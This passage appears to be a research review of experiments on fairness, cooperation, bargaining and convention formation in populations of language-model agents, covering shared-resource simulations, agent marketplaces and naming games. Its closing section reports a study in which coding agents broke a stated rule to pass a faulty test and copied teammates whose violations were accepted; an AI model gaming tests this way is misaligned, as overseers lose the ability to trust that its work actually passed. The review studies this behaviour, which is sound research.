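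In some experiments, agents learn to enforce cooperation only in a trivial sense. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over by the second round of strategy changes when the prompt did not state the costs of punishment, and cooperative strategies took over when it stated high costs. Because the experimenters assigned the agents their strategies and the model carried them out without error, the result mostly shows that a language model can act out an existing theory of punishment.

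### Sharing a lake

GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), comes closer to a problem of division. Agents share a resource that grows back, such as the fish in a lake, and have to agree on what each may take. If they take too much together, the resource collapses. Each month, the agents privately decide on their catch and then discuss it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models in the original study kept the resource going, mostly because the others failed to reason about long-term consequences.

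*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which used groups of five agents, lists equality among GovSim's metrics, along with survival, total gain, efficiency and overuse. But as in Harvest, a group that overuses the resource can still score high on equality.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B, and reported inequality as one of five measures. It combined the measures into a single score aimed at sustainability, so a group could score well by preserving the lake's fish while dividing the catch unequally. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

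In GovSim, all the agents have the same rights, so an equal catch may reflect their equal positions rather than a rule of fairness. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to take everything left in the shared pool. A group that shares well when everyone has the same rights might not restrain a member with more power.

### Choosing whom to deal with

Partner choice protects an agent only if the agent compares partners. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customer agents looked for restaurants or contractors. A customer agent could search, ask businesses for details, receive proposals and pay for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

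The customer agents hardly compared offers from different businesses, though in theory customers should benefit from this competition. They chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model, and almost never chose the third. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

Bansal and colleagues may go too far in concluding that businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from improving their offers. In a related test of whether agents favour whatever appears first in the search results, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals behind that conclusion were just as similar, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. Taking it would show that agents do not wait for alternatives, but not that they would reject a better offer they had already seen.

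Other results from the same market suggest that poor choices do hurt customers. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

The agents in this market did not learn from earlier deals. If businesses could learn, they might discover that a quick proposal usually wins and start to charge more, just as proposers offer less once they learn that a responder will accept less. The experiment therefore shows a weakness that could erode fair prices over time, but it does not show that prices would actually become less fair.

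Agents can choose partners more effectively when they have information about how others behave. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) had agents rate one another based on their own encounters and gossip. The agents strengthened ties with partners who had good reputations and cut ties with those who had bad ones. This can sustain cooperation, but losing partners for refusing to help is different from losing them for taking too much.

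People who choose partners often sort themselves by wealth and productivity, which leaves the poorest and least productive to partner with each other. Language models do not seem to sort themselves by personality. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents with an assigned personality chose similar partners less often than chance would predict. The experiment held the candidates' capability constant, so it did not test whether agents would compete for the most capable partners.

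Popularity may be a greater source of inequality. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes 13 populations of agents that chose among 48 songs. When agents chose independently, the Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares averaged 0.446. It rose to 0.706 when agents could see some information about others' choices, and to 0.794 when this social influence was stronger. These figures measure inequality among songs rather than agents, but if agents chose trading partners in the same way, a few agents would get most of the business even if every deal was fair.

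### When one agent bargains better than another

Most population experiments use copies of one model, so they leave out differences between models, a likely source of unequal shares. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of these differences. The company recruited 69 of its employees, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each an agent with a budget of $100. The agents chose trading partners and negotiated prices without human involvement. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents agreed on 186 deals, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

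The company also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

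Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. They used a seven-point scale on which the lowest score meant that a deal wronged one side and the highest that it wronged the opposite side, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people did not notice their disadvantage. But if the ends of the scale stood for the seller and the buyer, unfair deals could cancel out in the averages. Haiku did worse in both roles, so its bad sales and bad purchases would pull its average in opposite directions.

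The participants' rankings are better evidence. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This is close to an even split, though the sample is small.

Instructions to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the company accounted for sellers' initial asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. The same pattern appears in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), where an agent's own model explained two to eight times as much of the variation in results as its counterpart's. Agents that conceded early did worse. Doubao 2.0 Pro reached agreement after about two rounds and scored 0.55 for the gain it captured, while Claude Opus 4.6 bargained for more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models also bargained better, and the seller's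 model affected the outcome more than the buyer's.

An agreeable agent that treats copies of itself fairly may therefore get a small share when it meets a tougher one. Who got less in the simulated societies with two colours depended on a meaningless marker, but in these markets it depends on the model, so whoever can pay for the better agent gets the larger share.

Unequal information has less predictable effects. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a buyer and a seller bargained when only one of them was fully informed. With all five models, the uninformed side captured more of the gain, although economic theory predicts the opposite. With two Claude models, an uninformed buyer led the seller by 0.41, or about 70 to 30 if their shares add up to 1.

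Repeated interaction can instead produce extreme inequality without any agent making an unfair offer. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a betting market in which winners divided the pool after each of 40 rounds. The agent with the best information ended with at least 99.9 percent of the wealth in every run. Informed agents can make concessions when they bargain, but the betting pool gave them no way to do so. Small advantages also compound. If one agent's wealth grows by 20 percent relative to a rival's in every round, it will have about 1,470 times as much after 40 rounds.

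### Agreement without a leader

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed that agents can create a shared convention from scratch. In the naming game they used, two agents each pick a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. In the main experiment, 24 agents met in random pairs and chose among ten letters. Each agent's memory held only its last five interactions, and none was told that it belonged to a larger population.

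At first, most pairs failed to match. Agents usually kept their letter after a match and switched to their partner's after a mismatch. A letter that happened to be slightly more common therefore matched more often and gained more users. With three of the four models, every agent was using the same letter by about round 15. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The population could develop a preference that its members did not have individually. When the only letters were Q and M, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 percent of the time in the first interaction, which is statistically no different from half. A bias appeared once agents had mixed experiences:

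| What the agent had just experienced | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | M, 85% of the time |
| Played Q and met M, then played M and met Q | Q, 45% of the time |

The two histories are mirror images, so an unbiased agent would return to its original letter equally often in both. By the third interaction, agents were choosing M about 56 percent of the time. Each extra agent using M made M more likely to match, so this small majority usually grew until the population agreed on M.

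Ashery and colleagues then tested how stable an established letter was by adding committed agents that always used the other one. An agent that maximised its points would change letters only if it expected more than half of its partners to use the new one. But the share of committed agents needed to switch a population to the other letter ranged from 2 percent (one agent in 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents.

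These conventions have some features of a norm. Agents follow them with partners they have not met, and their choices depend on what they have learned to expect from others. Both agents lose points when one deviates, although no agent deliberately punishes it. But the choice of letter cannot be fair or unfair, because both agents always receive the same payoff. If the agents had to agree on who gets 70 percent of a sum, the same process could establish an unequal rule just as firmly.

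The models' initial tendency to offer half might help equal splits become the norm, much as a slight preference for the letter M helped populations settle on it. But individual agents' offers would not be enough to predict this, because some populations settled on letters that individual agents had seemed less likely to choose at first. Researchers therefore have to test fairness in the population itself, including with a few agents that persistently demand more than half.

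### Copying what others accept

A practice can also spread when agents see others get away with it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming tasks with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. Among agents that saw in a shared record that a teammate had broken the rule and had its work accepted, 94 percent broke it too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

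Marking the violation as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking spread between neighbours even without labels, and 44 percent of agents with a rule-breaking neighbour broke the rule, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped. The models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case.

A record of accepted low offers might spread unfair division in a similar way, although Vaid did not test this. A teammate's violation gave agents both a sign that the group tolerated it and a working method for passing the test. In a division game, every agent already knows how to make a low offer, so only the sign of tolerance would matter, and the effect could be weaker.

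The habit also depended heavily on what agents could remember. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted violation broke the rule again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes from the previous one, the figure fell to 39 percent. For agents like these, replacing members or clearing their records could weaken unfair practices but also erase fair ones.
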